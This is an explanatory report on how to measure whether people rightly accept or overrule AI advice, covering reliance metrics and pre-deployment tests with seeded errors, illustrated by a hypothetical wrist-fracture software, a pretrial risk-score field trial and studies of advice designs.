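| | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice overruled | Sensitivity | Criterion | Right decisions |
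|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first answers | 60 of 100 | 160 of 900 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 800 |
| Her final answers | 30 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 890 |
| If more reluctant | 10 of 100 | about 6 of 900 | 1.2 | 1.9 | about 904 |

The advice raised her accuracy by nine points without changing her sensitivity. She deferred to the AI more but got no better at picking out its mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier figures, in which she switched to 75% of the right advice that contradicted her and only 50% of the wrong advice. A doctor can produce that gap without assessing the advice if she knows which of her answers were close to guesses and gives those up first.

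The last row shows a drawback of aiming for accuracy. At this sensitivity, the doctor is more accurate than the AI only if she defers so often that she accepts roughly 80 or more of its 100 errors. If oversight is meant to stop dangerous errors, she needs better sensitivity, which she can't get by changing how willing she is to overrule the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal detection model to interpret ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it contradicted their first answer, and they kept a correct first answer 80% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it. The researchers conclude that people use advice too little overall and don't distinguish well enough between correct and wrong advice, two problems that would call for different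 remedies.

Benk and Miller applied the theory to the task instead of the advice. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those who worked without AI. At equal sensitivity, a lower threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. If the task were to judge whether a suspect matches a piece of evidence, this would mean more false accusations, which the accuracy score would not show.

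The researchers also say that experts are just as susceptible to this shift. Their evidence is that participants who knew more about the task shifted as much as the others. But all the participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

Signal detection has practical problems too. The usual formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. They also give no finite result if someone never overrules right advice, because Z of zero is minus infinity, so analysts have to adjust the data. When there are more than two possible answers, overruling wrong advice doesn't guarantee a right decision, so the hit rate and the correction rate are no longer the same.

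### Numerical estimates

When the advice is a number, people can go part of the way towards it. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice, which Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), include in a list of competing formulas:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose someone first estimates that an image has 1,000 dots, sees advice of 1,400 and settles on 1,300. The weight of advice is 300 divided by 400, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 usually means they adopted it completely.

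The formula doesn't include the true number, so it can't show whether following the advice made the person more accurate. Moving from 1,000 to 1,300 cuts the person's error from 400 to 100 if the image has 1,400 dots, but doubles it from 100 to 200 if the image has 1,100. A test therefore has to compare how much weight people give to good and bad advice, and also check their accuracy.

The formula gives no result when the first answer equals the advice. It also ignores direction, so someone who moved away from the advice to 700 would score 0.75 as well. The two distances that Biermann and colleagues reported in their dot experiment avoid both problems.

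### How often people follow advice, and in which cases

Counting mistakes can suggest the wrong remedy. The doctor made 110 mistakes, 70 by accepting wrong advice and 40 by rejecting right advice. Over-reliance looks like the bigger problem, yet she would have made only 100 mistakes if she had accepted all the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published research, where teams do worse than the AI alone although most of their losses come from accepting its errors.

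Their solution is to compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. The comparison covers only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. The example has 220 such cases, and the doctor followed the AI in 150 of them. If the scans contain enough clues for the ideal decision-maker to choose perfectly, the results are as follows.

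| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The better of the AI alone and the doctor alone | 900 |
| The ideal decision-maker | 960 |
| The ideal decision-maker, made to follow the AI in exactly 150 disagreements | 950 |
| The doctor | 890 |

The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 160 disagreements. The doctor follows it in only 150 and so makes ten fewer right decisions, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 60 right decisions by following the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by 60, the number of right decisions the ideal decision-maker gains over the doctor or the AI working alone, whichever does better. Telling the doctor to trust the AI more would therefore address only the reliance loss, a small part of her total loss.

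But nobody chooses perfectly, so 960 is an upper limit. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a scan is blurred. The AI is right in 130 of the 150 disagreements over clear scans, but in only 30 of the 70 over blurred scans. The best policy is then to follow the AI on clear scans and the doctor on blurred ones, which gives 910 right decisions. The doctor also followed the AI in 150 disagreements, so compared with this policy she has no reliance loss. Her whole shortfall of 20 decisions comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

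The result depends on what the ideal decision-maker could have known, which researchers have to estimate. Treating every case as unique overestimates the ideal decision-maker's performance because it allows for hindsight. Guo and colleagues use this estimate as an upper bound and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments and reached some different conclusions from the original researchers. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. The team did better than either the person or the AI alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance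 came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. The study was therefore a poor experiment for finding complementarity, whatever explanations the participants received. This is useful to know before testing overseers, because if a person has nothing to add to the system's advice, even a good interface can't make the person and system together perform better than the system alone.

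In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the advice had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss than those who saw the advice at once. Having people make their own prediction first may bring them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the advice.

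Guo and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of the framework. It assumes that the person chooses between two answers, so it doesn't suit estimates where people can settle in between. Discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudge the AI or themselves. A doctor who underestimates how often the AI is wrong on blurred scans needs different information from one who overestimates her own skill on clear ones.

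### Trust ratings and override counts

Trust is an attitude that may not match whether people follow advice, so asking overseers if they trust the system is not a reliable substitute for measuring their behaviour, although it would be much easier. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same without highlighted words (4.45) as with them (4.40), yet people who saw the highlighted words adopted noticeably more of the right advice.

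People who don't trust a system can also follow its advice because they are short of time or trust their own judgment even less. High trust might be justified because the system is good, or it might lead people to miss the system's errors. A questionnaire can help explain why overseers behave as they do, but it can't show whether they catch mistakes.

The override rate doesn't show whether people were right to overrule the AI, though employers can easily calculate it from the system's logs without knowing the right answers. The doctor overruled the AI on 70 of 1,000 scans, a rate of 7%. At that same rate, the team would have scored 97% if all 70 overrides had corrected the AI's mistakes, and 83% if all of them had been wrongful.

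A very high override rate can at least show that people are not outperforming the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is 90% accurate, people who follow less than 80% of its advice cannot be more accurate than the AI. Out of 1,000 cases, they would overrule more than 200, and even if they corrected all 100 of the AI's errors, they would introduce more than 100 new ones.

Frequent overrides may look careful even when people are overseeing the AI poorly. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people overruled about 14% of the AI's recommendations. The published breakdown implies that they overruled roughly 15% of the right advice and 13% of the wrong advice. Their final accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 67.4% for the AI.

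Accuracy is a better measure, but it can hide how an improvement came about. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is right 70% of the time. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the second, they follow 90% of the advice, and the 10% they reject is correct. The second group catches none of the AI's errors and improves only because it overrules the AI less often.

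### Disagreement between the measures

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no consensus on how to measure the appropriate use of advice. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final decision. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Applied to the fracture example, the three views give these labels:

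| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Scans | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 740 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
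| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The two views give very different results. On the traditional view, the doctor over-relied in 70 of 100 cases (70%) and under-relied in 40 of 900 (4.4%). On the view of Schemmer and colleagues, she over-relied in 30 of 60 cases (50%) and under-relied in 40 of 160 (25%). A company that wanted under-reliance to look rare could report the traditional figure without saying anything false.

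The dominance view is confusing in a different way, because it calls rightly changing a wrong answer "beneficial over-reliance." *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this view also uses odds ratios instead of percentages. One ratio that Campagner and colleagues list compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. The doctor gave up her right answer on 30 scans and kept it on 30, so her ratio is 1.

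Whether someone over-relies or under-relies on advice can depend on the definition. Schoeffer and colleagues say that people over-rely when they follow a larger share of the advice than is right. The doctor followed 93% of advice that was 90% accurate, so by this definition she over-relied. Guo and colleagues look only at cases where she and the AI disagreed. She followed the AI in 150 of these, and the perfect chooser would have followed it in 160, so by their definition she under-relied. The results differ because Schoeffer and colleagues count the 40 scans that she and the AI both got wrong as advice she followed, while Guo and colleagues leave them out.

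Similar differences appear in data from professionals. Campagner and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely between studies. Much of that agreement could have occurred without any advice, since competent doctors and good software often reach the same answer.

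Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures. They also note that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, and that researchers have mostly tested the measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, so it is unclear how well the measures work for professionals or for the open-ended output of generative AI. Until researchers agree on standard measures, a test report could publish the number of cases for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, as in the table above. Anyone could then calculate the percentages and ratios, although the method of Guo and colleagues would also need information about the individual cases.

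## How would a test before deployment be specified?

Walter asked for a test but left open who should take it, what cases they should see and what result would be good enough. In an invented example, four hospitals plan to use software that marks fractures on wrist X-rays for their emergency doctors. The software is right in 95% of cases. A specification might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
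|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to treat a wrist as broken before a radiologist has seen the X-ray |
| Overseers | 40 emergency doctors, chosen at random from the four hospitals' rotas |
| Setting | Sessions at the hours and pace of normal shifts, with the patient notes that doctors usually have |
| Cases | 3,000 archived X-rays, with reference answers from later scans or follow-up visits |
| Advice | The software's real output: 2,700 right answers, 180 subtle errors and 120 gross errors |
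| Comparison | Two doctors read each X-ray, one with the advice and one without. Testers also score the software's own answers. |
| Randomisation | A computer picks the two doctors and decides which of them sees the advice |
| Harm | A missed fracture counts as much as five false alarms |
| Pass marks | Fixed before the first reading |

### The decision, the people and the cases

The specification starts by naming the decision to be tested, because the same software can advise on several. For example, it might advise both a doctor deciding at 3 a.m. whether to put a wrist in plaster and the radiologist who checks the X-ray in the morning. The doctor has less time and less training in reading X-rays, so a good test result for one is weak evidence that the other will use the advice well.

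It also helps to write down how the system is likely to fail and what the overseer can do about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in hiring, where software transcribes what applicants say and then evaluates them. The main risk is that the transcription makes more mistakes for some applicants and in some technical conditions, so testers can include applicants with strong accents or bad microphones. The overseer is allowed to ignore the evaluation and assess the applicant independently, but the example leaves the choice to intervene to the overseer's training and discretion. Testers would still need a reference answer for each applicant to judge whether the overseer chose correctly.

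The hospitals should choose doctors at random because volunteers may be unusually interested in AI or unusually confident. The test should also match the pace of real work, because doctors who get unlimited time may catch errors that they would miss on a busy night. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume of cases is high.

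The experts who set the reference answers should not see the software's marks, or its mistakes could end up in those answers. Dropping X-rays on which the experts disagree would make scoring easier, but it would also remove some of the cases in which advice matters most.

Scoring the software's own answers needs no extra participants, but having doctors read each X-ray both with and without advice doubles the number of readings.

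If doctors switch back and forth between reading with and without AI advice, the advice may influence their later unassisted readings. In the dot experiment, advice from the first round influenced the guesses people made in the second round before they saw any advice. Testers can reduce this effect by having each doctor do all the unassisted readings first, but then practice and tiredness could affect the comparison. They can also assign each doctor to one condition for the whole test, but this requires more doctors, because a few very good ones may land in the same group by chance.

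### Why testers have to seed errors

If testers used X-rays in the order they arrived, an accurate system would make too few errors to study. If the software erred in 2% of cases, a doctor would have to read about 3,000 X-rays to see 60 errors, which would take 60 shifts at 50 X-rays a shift.

Catching all 60 errors would show only that the miss rate is probably below 5%. Overseers who miss 5% of errors have a 4.6% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰). Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three. After *n* errors without a miss, the true miss rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. If the overseers miss one error, the test needs 93 errors in total to support the same conclusion. The rule also assumes that the observations are independent, so 60 catches by one unusually alert doctor are much weaker evidence about other doctors.

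Testers therefore seed errors, which means they deliberately place wrong advice among the cases. The best errors to seed are ones the system has actually made. The hospitals can run the software on 6,000 archived X-rays with known answers and collect the 300 or so it gets wrong, without using any of the doctors' time.

Made-up errors are more convenient but may be too easy to catch. If a tester takes an obvious fracture and changes the advice to "no fracture", most doctors will notice. Real errors tend to occur in difficult cases, which can also mislead the doctor, as the Spanish study of family doctors found.

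Testers need to count subtle errors, such as a missed hairline crack, separately from gross ones, such as a missed break with the bones out of line. They can't assume that people will catch the gross errors, because the Zurich students who adjusted an algorithm's estimates were less likely to change the badly wrong ones. The archive may also contain too few gross errors, and testers may then have to make some, for example by attaching the marks from one patient's X-ray to another's.

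### Reweighting the results

Seeding changes the share of wrong advice, so the raw score from the test is misleading. Suppose that doctors correct 60% of the wrong advice (*c* = 0.6) and overrule 3% of the right advice (*o* = 0.03). If half the advice in the test is wrong, the accuracy formula gives

0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 78.5%

At work, where the software is right in 95% of cases (*a* = 0.95), the same behaviour gives

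0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 95.15%

The software alone would score 50% on the test and 95% at work. The doctors therefore score 28.5 percentage points higher than the software on the test, but only 0.15 points higher at work, or 15 more correct decisions in every 10,000.

The hospitals need to treat the mix of errors the same way. In their test, 180 of the 300 errors are subtle and 120 are gross. If doctors correct half the subtle errors and three quarters of the gross ones, they correct 60% overall. But if nine in ten errors at work are subtle, doctors correct only 52.5% of them, and the team's accuracy falls to about 94.8%, slightly below the software's. The hospitals need to know how often each kind of error occurs at work and how often doctors correct it.

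### When errors are rare

Reweighting assumes that doctors behave the same way however often the advice is wrong. Research on visual search gives good reason to doubt this. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that laboratory search tasks usually contain a target in half the trials, whereas breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

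Specialists also seem to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers added cancer cases to the everyday mammograms of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. The practice missed more of these cancers than six of its radiologists did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* gives one explanation, which is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner.

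The effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. All these studies also tested rare things in images, not rare mistakes in advice. Still, a doctor who has just seen 200 correct marks has an obvious reason to look less carefully at the next one.

Rare errors could change the result in two ways. Doctors might pay less attention and correct fewer errors while overruling just as much right advice. Or they might become more reluctant to overrule the software, which would also reduce wrongful overrides. The table shows both cases, assuming that the correction rate falls from 60% to 50%. The last row uses the signal detection formulas to keep the doctors' sensitivity the same.

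| 10,000 cases at work | Errors corrected (of 500) | Right answers overruled (of 9,500) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Doctors behave as in the test | 300 | 285 | 9,515 |
| Doctors pay less attention | 250 | 285 | 9,465 |
| Doctors are more reluctant to overrule | 250 | 156 | 9,594 |

Overall accuracy could go up or down, but 50 more errors reach patients either way. A hospital that relies on its doctors to stop dangerous mistakes would be less protected than the test suggested.

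No formula can fully correct for the effect of making errors more common in the test than at work, because nobody knows in advance how much this will change a given group of doctors' behavior. Testers can limit the problem by planting fewer errors. In the hospitals' test, 10% of the advice is wrong, which is twice the 5% rate at work but far below the 50% in some published experiments. Testers could also give some of the doctors a longer session at the 5% rate and check whether they correct a smaller share of the errors. They should avoid telling doctors how many errors to expect.

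### Pass marks

The testers should fix the pass marks before anyone reads an X-ray. Otherwise a provider can look at the results and choose the measure that came out best. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) raise a similar worry about audits, that people could defend any approach to oversight in hindsight as the best one possible.

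An obvious pass mark is that doctors using the software should outperform both doctors alone and the software alone. An improvement over the software alone can be very hard to prove. With 300 wrong and 2,700 right pieces of advice, the test measures the correction rate to within about 5.5 percentage points and the wrongful override rate to within about 0.6 points, even if every reading is independent. The doctors were estimated to add 15 right decisions per 10,000 to what the software achieved alone, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 fewer to 80 more than the software alone. To show that a contribution this small is above zero, the hospitals would need roughly 20 times as many readings.

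Weighting mistakes by harm can make the question easier to answer. Suppose all the software's errors are missed fractures and all the doctors' wrongful overrides are false alarms. In 10,000 cases, the doctors prevent 300 missed fractures and add 285 false alarms. If a missed fracture is as bad as five false alarms, the doctors prevent harm equal to 1,500 false alarms and add harm equal to 285, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

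The weights should depend on the final mistake, because a patient with a missed fracture is just as badly off whether the doctor accepted wrong advice or overruled right advice. In this example the weights largely determine the result, so the testers need to set them in advance too.

If the pass mark requires only that doctors do not do significantly worse with the software than without it, a tiny test is easy to pass, because it will rarely find a significant difference. It is better to require that the pessimistic end of the estimated range clears a set mark. The provider then has a reason to run a larger test, which narrows the range.

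Doctors can do well on average and still miss too many gross errors, so the hospitals might add a separate limit for these. If the hospitals want 95% confidence that doctors miss fewer than 5% of gross errors, the doctors can miss at most one of the 120 in the test.

### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University use *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* to find weaknesses that average scores can hide. Testers put people and software through increasingly difficult scenarios together and plot the pair's performance against the difficulty. They call the pair brittle if its performance collapses when conditions get hard.

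The researchers applied the method to nursing in a study published in June 2025. The participants were 12 licensed nurses and 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good participant would rate the emergencies high and the other patients low.

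The study compared participants' work without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, and with both.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

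The percentages appear to measure how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients, which would explain how a fall can exceed 100%. On that scale, a fall of 100% means participants were no more concerned about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a fall of 120% means they were more concerned about the other patients.

Some of the failures were on cases that participants judged easily on their own but the algorithm struggled with. Oversight should have worked best on these cases, because participants knew enough to correct the algorithm. But they misjudged them when they saw its misleading predictions. The researchers think the predictions changed how participants assessed the patients, and that neither laziness nor a deliberate choice to defer explains the result.

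An average could easily have concealed this. If the software improved performance by 60% on nine patients and worsened it by 110% on the tenth, the average would still be a gain of 43%. The researchers therefore want every test to examine people and AI together, and to report separately on cases where the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between. They say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes, so a hospital can't replace the test by assigning its most senior staff. (Experience did help the radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues.)

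The nursing study is a good model for choosing the advice, but a weaker one for the rest of the specification. Most participants were students, and they were not looking after a ward during the test. With more than 450 participants, the averages for each patient are precise, but ten patients can't represent every way the algorithm might fail. The university advertises the method as a way to predict performance beyond the test conditions, but the researchers say more cautiously in their article that all tests will miss some vulnerabilities.

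The reported results also don't show how often the worst cases would occur in a hospital. To estimate this, the hospital would have to score the algorithm on its own past patients and weight the results by how often each kind of case occurred. The weighted average would show whether the system helps overall, but the separate results are still useful for identifying which patients it endangers.

### A field trial of pretrial risk scores

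Testers can avoid some of the artificiality by running the trial on real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can promise to return (a signature bond).

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine factors about criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

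Seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decisions a little. Based on the published counts, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it. The judge required about 25% of people to post cash bail either way, while the software recommended it for about 36%.

The researchers can't easily tell which of these decisions were right. If the judge releases someone on a signature bond, they can see whether that person commits a crime, but if the judge imposes cash bail, they never learn what the person would have done under a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and employers have the same problem with applicants they reject.

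Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees recommendations only for the second. In the first group, 600 people get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, compared with 620 in the second. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since 20 more of them got one in the second group, about 20 fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. Nobody can say how many people in either group posted bail unnecessarily, but the difference between the groups is enough to judge whether the recommendations help.

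To finish the comparison, the researchers count the people who got a signature bond and then committed a crime, which they can observe directly. If there are 150 in the first group and 155 in the second, the recommendations prevented 20 mistakes and added five.

In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly change the number of mistakes, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They describe these estimates as relatively precise, so the recommendations probably did not make a large difference.

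Comparing the judge with the software alone is harder, because the software never decided a case. Of the 943 cases in which the judge saw no recommendation, the difficulty arises only in the 89 where the software recommended a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail. If the software recommended bail and the judge did not impose it, the outcome is known. If both chose bail, they were right or wrong together, so the case doesn't affect the difference between them. For those 89 cases, the researchers work out the best and worst results consistent with the data, which gives a range instead of a single number.

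Even with this uncertainty, the software alone would have imposed bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a signature bond followed by a violent crime. When the comparison is with a signature bond followed by a missed court date, the threshold is 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data do not settle whether the judge or the software did better. The software was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

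Following the software would have made the court in Dane County harsher, while Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following a different tool would have made the judges they studied more lenient. A test in one court therefore can't replace a test in another court that uses a different tool.

The method assumes that arrested people do not behave differently because the judge saw a score, and that scores in earlier cases do not influence later decisions. A judge who sees scores in half the cases could well start to assess the other half as the software does, though the researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk. They also treat bail as a mistake whenever the person would have behaved well without it, and as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved without it, even if bail would have prevented nothing. They present the results as an illustration because the results cover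 only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The researchers also used the old cases to evaluate a new system, the language model Llama 3, which was harsher than the judge too. A provider could check each software update the same way without a new trial, but this would not show how judges respond to the new advice.

### Repeated readings and cost

Testers can save money by having the same people read many cases, but they learn less from each extra reading. A careful doctor tends to be careful throughout, so 300 readings by one doctor say a lot about that doctor and little about the rest of the rota. A standard formula estimates how many independent readings a test is worth:

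effective readings = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *n* is the total number of readings, *m* is the number per doctor and *r* is the correlation between readings by the same doctor. In the hospitals' test, 40 doctors share the 300 X-rays with wrong advice, about 7.5 each. If *r* is 0.1, those readings give about as much information as 180 independent ones. If one doctor read all 300, they would give about as much as ten. Reusing X-rays causes the same problem, since the test covers only eight errors if all 40 doctors read the same eight.

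Each doctor could also read the same X-rays twice, once with advice and once without. This removes differences in skill from the comparison, so the test needs fewer doctors. But doctors may remember the images, so the two sessions should be weeks apart, and half the doctors should start with the advice.

At four minutes a reading, the hospitals' 6,000 readings would take 400 hours, or ten hours per doctor. The hospitals would also have to pay for reference answers and for people to design and analyse the test. Langer and colleagues note that this work takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that reliable conclusions often require several studies. A checklist is much cheaper, but it can confirm only that training took place or that a stop button exists. Langer and colleagues suggest using an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear result. That would save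 money, but a system could clearly pass a checklist and still have overseers who miss its errors.

Testing costs much more for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little instruction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that comprehensive tests are too expensive for most organisations that use agents. The specification above works best when the system gives one piece of advice per case and testers can collect its past mistakes.

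### Does behaviour in the test predict behaviour at work?

People who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual. Their behaviour may also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A test in the first month would have measured behaviour that didn't last. Langer and colleagues ask whether organisations should repeat a test after every software update or change of staff, but do not settle on an answer.

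Most of these differences make the test easier than the job. The doctors are alert, they suspect that some of the advice is wrong, and errors come up more often than at work. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If doctors miss half the gross errors in the test, they are unlikely to do better at the end of a night shift. If they catch nearly all of them, they have shown that they are able to, but they may still miss more at work. The main exception is a test that is harder than the job because it withholds useful information. For example, an emergency doctor can press on a sore wrist and ask where it hurts, which is impossible when the test uses archived X-rays.

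## Which designs help people use good advice and reject bad advice?

If the emergency doctors do badly in their test, the hospitals can change what the software shows, when it shows it, or how the doctors train and work. Researchers have tried many such changes, and most of those that make people reject more wrong advice also make them reject more right advice. Whether these changes help therefore depends on how often the system is right.

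### Three changes to a language model's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs. Their 400 participants, recruited online in the United States, answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong about half the time.

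One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third group saw the advice with the model's most uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to infer the model's recommendation.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

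| Design | Switched to right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and answer removal each made people reject significantly more wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people use less right advice, though with about 100 people in each group, those drops could be chance. Only the disclaimer group both used more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. Its advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04) when the researchers combined the two measures into one ratio, but they tested three designs on two tasks, so one result at that level may be luck. No design significantly changed how many final answers were right. Across all the groups, 46% were right, compared with the 62% people would have reached if they had always chosen the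 correct answer when either they or the AI had it.

A design that looks good when half the advice is wrong can do harm when most of it is right, because there is then more right advice for people to reject. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the system was right more often than the physicians. If highlighting had the same effect there as on the LSAT questions, physicians would have adopted about 24 fewer right answers from the system and kept only about nine more of their own.

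In the jar task, no design significantly improved the balance between using good advice and resisting bad advice. Removing the final step of the model's calculation had the largest effect. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think the advice was worth the effort of finishing the calculation.

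### Explanations

An explanation can help an overseer if it makes the answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, and reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand. If software draws a box around a suspected crack in a wrist, the doctor can look there and decide within seconds whether the crack is real. If it instead lists the patient's age and the shape of the bone as factors that raised the score, the doctor knows more about the software but still has to search the whole image.

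The box lets the doctor check a false alarm quickly. But the software draws no box around a fracture it misses, so finding that fracture takes the doctor as long as it did before.

Citations are also meant to make advice easier to check. The table shows how physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues responded to the system's citations when either the physician or the system was right, but not both.

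| | Switched to the system's right answer | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a supporting citation | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
| Saw no supporting citation | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

Citations helped indicate whether the system was right. It was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But the physicians relied on citations too much. In 75 cases where they saw no support, the system was right in 50 and the physicians were initially right in 25. They ended up right in 40, but would have been right in 50 if they had accepted every answer from the system. A missing citation may have made them too sceptical, and one that seemed to fit may have led many of them to abandon a right answer.

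Explanations can also persuade people without helping them check the advice. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology (He, 2025), found that analogies and chat interfaces may give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer gets harder to verify, which fits the cost-benefit account.

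And as in the dot experiment, an explanation may help people notice that the advice is wrong without helping them find the right answer.

### Confidence scores and warnings

A system can show a confidence score with each answer, such as "80% sure". *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves from designs that show them how reliable the system is. Confidence scores are the second kind. They are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are right, and likewise at every other level.

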